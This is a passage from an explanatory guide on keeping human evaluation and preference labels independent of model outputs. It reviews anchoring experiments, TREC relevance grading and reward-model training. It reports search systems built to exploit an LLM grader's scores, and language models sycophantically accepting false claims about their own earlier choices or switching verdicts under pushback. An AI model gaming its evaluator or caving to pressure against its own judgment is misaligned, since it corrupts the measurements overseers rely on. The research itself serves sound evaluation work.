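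Telling the model to ignore such information does not reliably work. With a warning in the prompt, GPT-4.1's average accuracy on the second group of messages no longer fell, but the model still switched to the planted label in 4% of the cases it had judged correctly. When the model graded a text, the warning did not reduce the effect, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the effect worse. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant information out of the prompt.

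A team also can't rely on the model's explanations to reveal a leak. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models comparing two responses favoured the one labelled as an expert's or a human's. They also favoured responses labelled as recent, but on a creative writing dataset one model never mentioned that label in its explanations and another mentioned it only 5% of the time. A better check is to run the model twice on a sample of items, with and without the suspect information, and count how many answers change.

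Human labels can also influence a model's judgments through the worked examples in its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied how many of the example answers were labeled "accept". With balanced examples, the model accepted about as many answers as people did. When most examples were acceptances, it accepted 86% of answers on one dataset and 83% on another, 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points more than people did. Examples that were mostly rejections had no comparable effect. A team should therefore balance its examples and take them from outside the test items.

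In forecasting, developers often deliberately show models the crowd's view. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls the market price the most powerful single input for questions that have one. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that models gave better-calibrated probabilities when they treated the market price as a starting point to evaluate. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) report that models in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) also became more accurate when shown the human crowd's median. This is a good way to produce a forecast, but averaging the result with the crowd's forecast counts the crowd's view twice. To avoid that, a team can first ask for a forecast without showing the price, then store the later one as a revision, as it would for a person.

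A user's stated opinion can also influence the model. Bajaj and Tiganj cite earlier work on sycophancy, which found that assistants trained with RLHF sometimes agreed with the user's beliefs instead of answering truthfully. A prompt such as "I think this review is fine, do you agree?" gives the model the human answer, just as a label would.

### How the protocol fails

Even a team that follows every step during annotation may already have lost independence if a model helped write its guidelines. In *WhoSaidIt*, experts used GPT-4o to summarise patterns in sample sentences, then wrote new guidelines from its suggestions. These settled many unclear cases, such as "This is a vegetarian restaurant", which no longer counts as evidence that the speaker is vegetarian. They also changed the labels considerably. Agreement between the old and new labels (kappa) was 0.80 for elderly speakers but only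 0.17 for female speakers, partly because the new guidelines stopped annotators from inferring a speaker's gender from their partner's. The new definitions may well be better, and the team had deliberately picked many items on which a model disagreed with the old labels. But annotators who follow guidelines shaped by a model may reproduce its interpretation without seeing its answers. To check for this, a team can have people label a sample under both versions of the guidelines. If the new version brings their labels closer to those of the model that helped write it, but not to those of other models, the guidelines are a likely cause.

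Feedback during a batch can have a similar effect. An annotator who sees the model's answer after every review may learn that it treats any mention of a refund as a billing problem, and start to do the same. The annotator still answers each item before seeing the model's answer, but agrees with it more and more often. If the items are in random order, the team can check for this by comparing agreement in the first and last parts of the batch. With 200 items in each part and agreement around 70%, a rise of less than about 9 percentage points could easily be chance. A second group of annotators who receive no feedback helps the team separate learning about the model from learning about the task.

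If a stored answer was last edited after the model's answer was revealed, or if a project with hundreds of reveals contains no revisions, the software has probably kept only each person's last answer. Nobody can recover the overwritten first answers, so the team should test the software with a few dummy items before the project starts.

Discussion between annotators makes their errors more alike. The *WhoSaidIt* annotators flagged borderline sentences, the team discussed them, and the conclusions went into the guidelines. This makes labels more consistent, but if people discuss an item before labelling it, several labels may rest on one person's argument. Signs of this include identical phrases in the written reasons and errors that match more often within a team than between teams. Annotators can instead discuss items after their labels are locked, and the team can apply any new rule from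 the next batch onwards, under a new version number.

The adjudicator may also guess which answer came from the model. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes how a Houston laboratory slipped test cases into its analysts' ordinary work. The analysts recognised 51 of 901, some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. A model's polished explanation could similarly reveal its source, so the team should shorten both explanations and put them in the same format, or show only the answers. The team can also ask adjudicators to guess the source. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

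Hiding sources matters for automated adjudicators too. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) gave models two summaries by the same language model but labelled one as the work of an older machine-learning method. The labels shifted 29% to 51% of verdicts towards the side they favoured, depending on the model.

Finally, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a "rubber-stamp effect", in which tired annotators who check a model's labels start to agree passively. It suggests planting errors in the model's output and rewarding annotators who find them. In a blind-first protocol, the planted errors would test the revisions, since annotators give their first answers before they see the model's output.

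### What the extra step costs

The experiments on order showed that people take little more time to judge an item before seeing the model's label than after. Most of the extra time comes from having people judge the items at all, instead of checking a model's labels or leaving the work to the model. Duolingo, the language-learning company behind *WhoSaidIt*, reports that a labelling job that used to take annotators about two weeks now takes about three hours with model prompts.

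Expert time is especially costly. The doctors who relabelled MedQA took an average of 255 seconds per question, including the reveal. With three doctors for each of 1,273 questions, that is about 270 hours, or $27,000 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour. In *MedPAIR* (2025), trainee doctors took about 3.3 minutes to answer a medical question and then rate the relevance of each sentence in the case. At least three trainees did this for every question, so each question took about ten minutes of trainee time in total.

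For a simpler task, suppose that annotators earn $30 an hour and spend two minutes labeling each of 500 items, plus half a minute on the reveal and any revision. Their work costs $625. Suppose also that they disagree with the model on 100 items, and that an adjudicator earning $90 an hour spends three minutes on each of those and on each of 40 items where they agree. Adjudication then costs another $630. Leaving out the reveal would save only $125.

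A team with thousands of items can save work by running the protocol on a random sample. If a person and a model agree on 80% of 400 randomly chosen items, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, however large the full collection is.

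## Building test labels when annotators can see the model's labels

If annotators review a model's labels and the team then uses the reviewed labels to test the same model, the model has influenced the labels it is scored against. Many teams have annotators review a model's labels because this looks cheaper than labelling from scratch and safer than trusting the model alone.

### Suggested themes for vaccine discussions

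Schroeder and colleagues recruited 410 crowdworkers for the experiment in which GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79. A control group labelled quotations from a list of 20 themes without help. Three other groups saw GPT-4's choices while labelling. One group saw them as a line of "suggested tags" under the quotation, another saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw them as highlighted options in the answer form. The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that each quotation's five annotators also chose.

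| Annotators who had to choose the label | No suggestions shown | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

When annotators couldn't see GPT-4's suggested labels, the majority left out 60% of them. When annotators could see the suggestions, at least two-thirds of those omitted labels were included. Agreement among all five annotators was highest, at 38%, when the suggestions were already highlighted, so the design of the form probably matters too.

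The F1 score depends on how many labels the model and the answer key share:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{labels in both}}{\text{labels from the model} + \text{labels in the key}}$$

Suppose a model assigns a theme to 30 quotations, unaided annotators assign it to 20, and 10 quotations are on both lists. F1 is 2 × 10 / (30 + 20), or 0.40. If the annotators see the model's suggestions and accept ten more, their list grows to 30 quotations, 20 of which are also on the model's list, and F1 rises to 2 × 20 / (30 + 30), or 0.67.

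The increase varied widely between themes. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for health education and support, but stayed at 0.81 for discussion of the post-pandemic future. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may understand some themes differently from the crowd, in which case its suggestions change what the label means. The suggestions can also alter a study's findings. Unaided annotators found only 4 quotations in which people said they based their vaccine decision on data, while those who saw suggestions found 19. A health department reading the second set of labels would think this motive was about as common as wanting to get back to normal.

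The suggestions did not save time. Unaided annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each quotation, while the assisted groups averaged 66 to 79 seconds, possibly because they also had to rate the suggestions. The assisted annotators felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided annotators.

The experiment used old models, including GPT-4 from 2023, and a current model's suggestions would probably deserve to be accepted more often. The annotators were crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous task, and experts might overrule more suggestions.

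### Which wrong suggestions survive

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, chose a task with definite answers so they could count how often annotators accepted a wrong suggestion. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and knew which were wrong.

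The experiment randomly varied three things. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one, while others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect. Half the participants could earn a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then measured performance on seven more tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

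Whether annotators corrected an error depended mostly on the kind of error. They left 18% of figures with a typing error uncorrected, and about 23% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They left 69% uncorrected when they had to apply the task's definitions to see that a figure was wrong.

People who had to type in a correction rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the others). Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference.

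A week earlier, about 1,200 participants had answered questions about their attitude to AI. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall. This is only a correlation, but Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do, and so may miss errors when they check a model's labels themselves.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these errors came from deferring to the AI. Some annotators may not have understood the definitions. On one table, the suggested figure was right, but recognising this took specialist knowledge. Only 21% of annotators accepted it, so most were not deferring blindly on that table.

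### Search results at TREC

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which compares search systems, since 1991. Each system returns a ranked list of documents for each topic. The organisers pool the highest-ranked documents from all the systems, and human assessors decide which are relevant. TREC is divided into separate competitions called tracks. According to Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, grading a typical track takes about six contractors two to four weeks.

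A 2024 track tested systems that find passages for a language model to use in its answers. Its organisers compared four ways of grading the passages, using a tool called UMBRELA that prompts a language model for a relevance grade:

- UMBRELA graded every passage without human help.
- Assessors graded passages without any involvement from UMBRELA.
- UMBRELA removed passages that it considered irrelevant, and assessors graded the rest without seeing its grades.
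- UMBRELA removed passages in the same way, and assessors saw its grades for the rest and could change them.

The organisers scored each system by nDCG@20, which measures how well it ordered its first 20 results. Each relevant passage earns points for its grade, with a discount that grows further down the list. Dividing the total by that of the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{nDCG@20} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{20} g_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}$$

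Here gᵢ is the grade of the passage in position i. If there are only three passages, with grades 3, 2 and 0, a system that lists them in the order 3, 0, 2 scores 0.94, and one that lists them in the order 0, 2, 3 scores 0.65.

Each set of grades therefore produces its own ranking of the systems. Kendall's tau for two rankings is the share of system pairs that they order the same way minus the share that they order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when the rankings disagree on half of the pairs. The table compares the rankings from each human procedure with those from UMBRELA alone.

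| What the assessors worked with | Tau on single topics | Tau on the overall ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All pooled passages, no grades shown | 0.553 | 0.890 |
| Passages that UMBRELA had kept, no grades shown | 0.616 | 0.885 |
| Passages that UMBRELA had kept, with its grades | 0.718 | 0.867 |

On single topics, the blind assessors' grades and UMBRELA's grades ordered roughly 22% of pairs differently. When assessors saw UMBRELA's grades, this fell to about 14%, a drop one would expect if the grades influenced them. But the three procedures used different topics, so no passage received both a blind and an assisted grade, and the assisted topics may have been easier to agree on.

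In the overall rankings, all three procedures disagreed with UMBRELA on only 6% or 7% of pairs. An overall ranking averages over many topics, which evens out much of the disagreement on any one of them. Label changes that raise or lower every system's score by a similar amount also don't change the ranking. So a team could see a stable ranking and wrongly conclude that seeing the grades had not affected its assessors.

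### When a model chooses the items

In the filtering procedure, the assessors never saw UMBRELA's grades, but any relevant passage that UMBRELA had removed stayed out of the answer key.

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 passages, 200 of them relevant. The model keeps 250 passages, 170 of them relevant, and discards the other 750, 30 of them relevant. If assessors grade only the kept passages, the answer key will list only 170 relevant passages, even if the grading is perfect. The model then appears to have found every relevant passage when it found 85%, and its F1 rises from 0.76 to 0.81. Another system that finds the missing 30 gets no credit for them, and loses points if it ranks them above passages in the key.

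TREC's usual pooling also leaves out passages, since nobody grades a document that no system ranked highly. But many different systems contribute to the pool, so one system's mistake is less likely to keep a relevant document out of it.

A team that needs a filter can have people grade a random sample of the passages the filter discards. In the example, a sample of 200 discarded passages would contain about eight relevant ones. Scaling up to all the discarded passages gives an estimate of 30 missed passages, with a margin of about 20 either way. This is enough to show that the filter loses relevant passages, and a larger sample would narrow the margin.

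Choosing items that a model gets wrong causes the opposite bias. TREC's 2025 Million LLM track asked participants to predict which language models would answer a question well. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), NIST assessors wrote the test questions while viewing answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano and Phi-4, and looked for questions that these models answered badly. This produces difficult questions but is unfair to those three models. If two models each answer 70% of ordinary questions correctly and their errors are independent, then on a test made only of questions the first model got wrong, the first would score 0% and the second 70%.

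### Could model labels replace human ones?

The organisers of the 2024 comparison concluded that UMBRELA's grades could replace fully manual ones for ranking systems. They also saw no obvious benefit in giving people the model's help, because it did not bring the results closer to those of blind assessors.

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) objects that the correlation of 0.89 owes much to weak systems, which any reasonable grader would put at the bottom. Researchers mostly use these tests to see whether a new system beats the best existing ones. Among the 20 best systems by human grades, tau was only 0.51, so human and UMBRELA grades ordered nearly a quarter of the pairs differently. The system ranked first by UMBRELA would have come fifth with human grades.

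Some of this drop is unavoidable, because leading systems have similar scores and small differences in grading can reorder them. Two groups of human assessors would also agree less about the top 20 than about the whole field. Clarke and Dietz do not compare two human groups, and they acknowledge that their results may be noisy because only 27 topics were manually graded. UMBRELA did not reproduce this human ranking of the best systems, but a second human panel might not have done much better.

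Their other evidence concerns systems that imitate the grader. Clarke's team had entered one designed to exploit automatic grading. It collected results from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and ranked the passages by grade. The system placed 5th under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under human grades.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to reorder its results. The reordering improved the systems by human grades, so developers would have good reason to do it. But it also made UMBRELA much less useful as a judge. Among the 60 best systems, its agreement with people fell from about 0.85 to 0.63. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human ones.

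Soboroff, who works at NIST and also took part in the 2024 comparison, argues more generally that deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task whether a search system or a grader does it. If a model writes the answer key, its own judgments get a perfect score by definition, and a better system loses points each time it correctly differs from the key. Soboroff accepts that human keys have the same limit, but argues that human performance is the standard search systems aim for. The language models that write keys are also likely to be part of the systems being tested.

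The main problem with a model-written answer key is that it gives higher scores to systems that share the model's errors. Suppose such a key for yes/no questions is right 90% of the time. A system that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, matches the key on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of questions. An independent system that is right 90% of the time matches it on 82%, so an imperfect key can still rank independent systems correctly. But the model that wrote the key scores 100%, ahead of the more accurate system. The problem gets worse as more systems use the same model.

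Soboroff still sees uses for models in grading. A model trained on human grades for the test topics has information that the competing systems lack, so it can reasonably extend those grades to more documents. A model could also look for an assessor's mistakes, but Soboroff warns against simply asking assessors whether they meant the other answer, because people tend to trust the computer too much.

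### What happened after 2024

TREC continued to use both people and models. In 2025 it invited teams to submit automatic relevance grades, and five groups sent in 36 sets. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 between the best sets and human grades. The topics that year were long descriptions of what a searcher wanted to know, which probably made grading harder. These figures measure agreement on individual grades, so they don't show whether the automatic grades would have ranked the systems correctly.

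By then several tracks relied on model graders, and each had chosen its own. *TREC Auto Judge*, TREC Auto-Judge's proposal for a new track, noted that there was little evidence that these were the best choices. After a pilot in 2025, Auto-Judge became one of seven tracks in 2026, according to TREC's *Call for Participation*. Teams submit automatic graders, and the track ranks the graders by how well their results match official human assessments. In its instructions, the track set a deadline of 30 September 2026 and promised the human assessments only after that year's conference, so the graders could not have used them.

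Some researchers from opposite sides of the dispute now work together. Dietz worked with Ronak Pradeep, who contributed to the 2024 comparison, on *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automatic graders. Soboroff helped to develop the method in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Voorhees and colleagues, 2025), which divides the grading between people and a model. The model's predictions guide which documents people grade, and the human grades then improve its predictions for the rest. People can still grade without seeing the model's predictions, although the model influences which documents they see. In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026), people first grade a small pool of highly ranked documents, and a model then uses their grades as guidance for grading the others.

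Some test collections already have answer keys written by models. Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, tested Jev, a model built for quick decisions, as a grader on four collections. On the two with human keys, Jev's grades produced system rankings very close to the human ones (tau between 0.90 and 0.93). Fernandes and Pereira cite Ellen Voorhees, a specialist in search evaluation, who argued that rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 are equivalent because rankings based on different human assessors usually agree about that well.

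Jev's individual grades agreed better with model-written keys than with human keys. Its weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.68 and 0.82 on the two collections with model-written keys and 0.52 and 0.65 on the two with human keys. An expert had reviewed the key that gave 0.82. The higher agreement may mean that models share a way of grading that the expert's review didn't remove, but the collections also differ in subject and number of grades, either of which could affect kappa.

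### Pre-filled error marks in translation

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan had a better experience with pre-filled labels in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024). Professional translators marked errors in English-to-German translations and then scored each segment, usually about a sentence, from 0 to 100. In one version of the task, a tool based on GPT-4 had already marked possible errors, and the translators could delete, change or add marks. The tool was designed to mark too much, because deleting a wrong mark is quicker than finding a missing one.

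The pre-filled version cut the time per marked error from 71 to 31 seconds, but the time per segment fell only about 10%, from 58 to 52 seconds. Most of the improvement per error came from the increase in marks, from about 0.5 to 1.6 per segment. A team that pays for a fixed number of segments would save little.

Zouhar and colleagues found little sign of automation bias. The translators edited as many marks at the end of the task as at the beginning. The researchers also planted errors that the tool had not marked, such as replacing the end of a sentence with nonsense. Translators with pre-filled marks caught 71% of these, compared with 56% for unaided translators. But the aided translators scored the damaged translation below the intact one in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for the unaided translators.

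These tests show that the translators kept paying attention, but attentive people can still be influenced. The tool had a large effect when measured by the change in the labels, as in the vaccine experiment. Translators who saw the tool's marks ended up with 1.63 marks per segment, close to the tool's own 1.51, compared with 0.45 without the tool's marks. They also gave the translations a lower average score, 77 instead of 82.

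The influence may have improved the scores. On individual segments, the assisted scores agreed more closely with a separate set of detailed expert annotations than the unaided scores did. Many of the additional marks could correspond to real errors that unaided translators missed or didn't bother to mark. Assisted translators also agreed more with one another, though they had all started from the same marks.

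The two experiments differ most in what the labels were for. The vaccine labels were used to score the model that had suggested them. The translators were comparing 13 sets of translations, most of them unrelated to GPT-4, so a tendency to mark too many errors would affect all the sets in much the same way. The translators were also professionals who gave the final score themselves.

One of the translation systems used GPT-4, and it came first both by the tool's marks and by the assisted translators' scores. It may have been the best system, but Zouhar and colleagues treat the result as a sign that their method favours systems built on the model that makes the marks. They suggest using two different models to make the marks. They also warn against using the method to evaluate automatic quality measures, since the tool is itself such a measure.

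The tool could also save work by filtering out segments that people don't need to review. It found no errors in about 24% of segments, and in nearly nine out of ten of these the translators added none either. Giving all of these segments a perfect score without human review changed the order of only one pair of systems. The filter worked here because its mistakes were rare and fairly evenly spread across systems. If one system made errors that the tool couldn't detect, a filter would keep people from reviewing the segments that should lower that system's score.

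### Answers written with a model's answer in view

Some tests need reference answers written by experts instead of labels, and the same problem arises if the experts can see what a model wrote. For HealthBench (2025), which tests how well chatbots discuss health, OpenAI asked physicians to write ideal replies. Some worked without AI, and others could start from several replies by OpenAI's models. The unaided physicians' replies scored lower than the models' own. Physicians who started from replies by September 2024 models improved on them, but those who started from replies by April 2025 models did not, on average.

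Because OpenAI kept the conditions separate, the comparison shows how much the physicians added to the models' replies. If it had mixed the replies and called them the human standard, that standard would have risen with each new model, even if the physicians had learned nothing. The standard would also have been closer to the models' choice of content and style, which could favour similar models in a later comparison. The unaided physicians' low scores don't necessarily mean that they knew less medicine, since people and chatbots may differ in how much they write and what they include.

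### When to use pre-filled labels

Pre-filled labels are acceptable if nobody will use them to score the model that suggested them, a closely related model or a system built on either. The team should also check, on a random subsample labeled without the suggestions, that the suggestions don't make the labels worse. Pre-filled labels can therefore be suitable for a set used only to train a classifier, but not for an answer key for the next version of the same model, however carefully people review them.

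*ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) followed this kind of rule. Experts assessed the risk of bias in 521 reports of clinical trials in children, 245 by hand and 276 with suggestions from GPT-3.5. The researchers published all the assessments but used only the 245 manual ones to evaluate language models. In the assisted group, the experts kept 57.6% of the model's answers, but this figure alone doesn't show how much the model influenced them.

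To measure that influence, a team needs blind and assisted labels for the same items. Suppose it has 2,000 yes/no items and randomly picks 300 before anyone sees the model's output. One group of annotators labels the 300 blind, and a similar group labels them with suggestions, along with the other 1,700. Each annotator works in only one way, so that nobody brings the model's habits to the blind items. The results might be:

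| Result on the 300 items | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blind label agrees with the model | 210 | 70% |
| Assisted label agrees with the model | 252 | 84% |
| Blind and assisted labels differ | 60 | 20% |

The suggestions raised agreement with the model by 14 percentage points. In the simple copying model described earlier, this means annotators copied the model's label on about 47% of items.

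To find out which labels are better, an adjudicator reviews the 60 items on which the two labels differ, without knowing which label is which. If the adjudicator picks the assisted label 40 times and the blind label 20 times, a split that would seldom happen by chance, the suggestions corrected more errors than they caused. The team can then reasonably use suggestions to label the remaining 1,700 items for training data. It should still test the model on the 300 blind items, where the measured 70% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

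The subsample should also show whether some labels became much more common, as "basing decisions on data" did in the vaccine experiment. A sample of 300 items may be too small for rare labels. A label that applies to 2% of items would appear only about six times, so a team that cares about it needs a larger blind sample.

Timing both groups is also worthwhile, since suggestions did not make the vaccine annotators faster and cut the translators' time per segment by only about 10%. A team that uses suggestions can make accepting one take as much effort as rejecting it, for example by asking annotators to type the figure they found in either case. Beck and colleagues propose another way to equalize the effort, in which one group only judges whether each suggestion is right and a second group corrects the rejected ones.

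## Collecting preference data for training language models

A team can keep an annotator from seeing another judge's opinion of two language model responses. It can't hide everything a model wrote, because the annotator has to read both responses to compare them.

Seeing a model's verdict on the responses, or a critique of them, in the annotation tool can also distort the annotator's choice. So can reading a response that argues persuasively for a wrong answer before working on the problem, or having an AI assistant open during the task. The harm depends partly on how training uses the labels.

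### How a label becomes a reward

Another way to write the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section shows that only the gap between the two responses' scores matters:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]}}$$

For each record, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen response scored one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scored one point lower. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average penalty, which brings the gaps between scores into line with how often annotators choose each response.

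Suppose 60% of annotators working alone prefer response A to response B. The best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points in favour of A. The table shows what happens if 30% of the labels come from somewhere else.

| Source of the labels | Share preferring A | Fitted lead of A |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators judge for themselves | 60% | 0.41 |
| 30% of labels are coin tosses | 57% | 0.28 |
| 30% of labels copy a displayed verdict for B | 42% | −0.32 |

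Annotators who choose by coin toss shrink A's lead but don't reverse it, so a large enough sample will still show that A is ahead. When annotators instead copy a verdict that favors B, B comes out ahead, and adding more annotators who see the same verdict raises the reward model's confidence in the wrong order.

Many datasets have only one label per pair, so the averaging happens across pairs. For example, if a displayed verdict consistently favours longer responses, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to longer responses. A bias worth half a point would make the longer of two equally good responses win 62% of the time. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of that bias more precise. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) argues more generally that labels record which response won but not why, so training can reward unwanted traits that happen to accompany quality.

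Random errors still do harm. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some of them. The average score gap between the two responses in test pairs halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong in a model with 86 million parameters, and when about 33% were wrong in a model with 2 billion. For nearly even preferences, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts halving at 25%.

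Wrong labels affected the order of the responses less than the gap. With 10% of labels wrong, the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% wrong, accuracy was still above 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. A team that monitors only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of signal.

To see whether the loss matters in use, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had the corrupted reward models pick the best ones. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. The picks got worse as the share of wrong labels rose, and at 50% they were no better than random choices. Yet the scores each corrupted model gave its own picks rose as it chose from more candidates. A team might mistake this rise for progress, but it is expected because adding candidates can't lower the highest score.

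Errors did more harm on close pairs. With 30% of labels wrong at random, the smaller model reversed the original model's order on about 20% of test pairs. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of training pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model reversed the order on 40%. Annotators probably rely on a displayed verdict most when they find two responses hard to tell apart, so copied labels may do more harm than one would expect from their number.

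### Choices that people do not recognise as their own

The formula treats each label as evidence of a preference that the annotator already had. Wu tested how well annotators know their own choices by adapting an experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice when someone has swapped your choice for another. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

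Wu recruited 50 people through the crowdwork site Prolific. Each compared 20 pairs of AI responses side by side and picked the better response in each. On half of the trials, Wu then showed them one of the two responses on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a reason. On four of those ten trials, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

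Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the response they had not picked, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and they praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

The 91% figure is probably too high as a measure of how many people were fooled. Participants sometimes gave reasons that matched the response they had actually chosen, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have noticed but not wanted to complain. Wu replies that this makes no difference to training, because an annotation platform records the annotator's label but not their unspoken doubts.

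The experiment shows that a written reason is weak evidence that a label is the annotator's own. If a tool pre-selects a response, or a model's verdict changes the annotator's mind, they may sincerely justify the resulting label. This is another argument for collecting reasons before annotators see the model's verdict, as a blind-first protocol does. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, since participants had both responses in front of them when they chose but only one when they explained.

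People may not catch software errors either. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset with AI-generated ratings. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, but someone found it only months after release, while inspecting the data by hand.

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models. Each model compared 200 pairs and explained its choices, and Wu then calmly told the model it had preferred the other response. Nine models almost never accepted this false statement, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. The models had an advantage over the people because their earlier answers were still in the conversation. When those answers gave no reasons for the choice, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from under 2% to 52%.

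Open disagreement had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu correctly stated the model's choice but added that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models with usable results, the median model switched 91% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may switch less often.

### Whether the same person gives the same label twice

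Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, and may answer differently when asked again. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in two collections of human ratings.

The first, PRISM, contains some exchanges that the same person rated more than once. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Some of the instability was more meaningful. Another annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

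In the second collection, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, from 0 to 100. Some prompts made the same request in different words, and 17% of the pairs of ratings on these prompts differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, an annotator scored one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

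Ghafouri and colleagues then measured how inconsistently each person rated prompts on the same theme. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. According to the paper's main text, removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix simulation with five annotators per prompt, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half took part, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did.

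The inconsistent annotators' ratings therefore differed systematically from the others', and dropping those annotators would shift the data in a particular direction. It is uncertain whether that would bring the data closer to the truth. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity, so someone who distinguishes carefully between mild and severe ones may look inconsistent by this measure. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering leads to better reward models. Because the annotators rated single prompts, the 18.6% does not estimate how many pairwise preferences are unreliable.

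A team can cheaply check whether its annotators are consistent by showing them some items twice, with at least 20 others in between. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. But consistent annotators aren't necessarily independent, because someone who copies the same model's verdict both times will also pass. The team should therefore show the repeats without any model's verdict.

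### Ratings and pairwise choices

Developers often collect pairwise choices because they expect people to find comparing easier than scoring. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students score and compare the same 720 pairs of responses. In one task, the students rated each response on its own, from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response, or neither, and indicated how large the difference was. Two students labelled each pair.

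Neither format produced clearly better agreement. Weighted kappa between annotators was 0.48 for the separate ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons. Converting the ratings into a simple choice of A, B or neither gave 0.38, compared with 0.40 for direct choices.

The labels themselves differed more than these figures suggest. Each student's direct choice exactly matched the choice implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved "neither", and outright reversals made up about 12%. Some mismatches would occur even if people repeated the same task, as the PRISM ratings show. But the formats also produced disagreement on different items. How far two annotators disagreed about a pair in one format was only weakly correlated (0.2) with how far they disagreed about it in the other.

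The format used to collect preferences affects which preferences a team records. A team measuring the influence of an AI assistant should use the same format with and without the assistant. Otherwise, it may attribute differences caused by the format to the assistant.

### When annotators may consult AI

Some developers openly let annotators use AI. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Skywork AI, is a large example. The team gathered 40 million publicly available preference pairs, selected 26 million, and trained eight reward models on them.

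Annotators could use search engines and leading language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, under written rules:

- They could not rely entirely on a language model for a label.
- They had to use a search engine to check facts.
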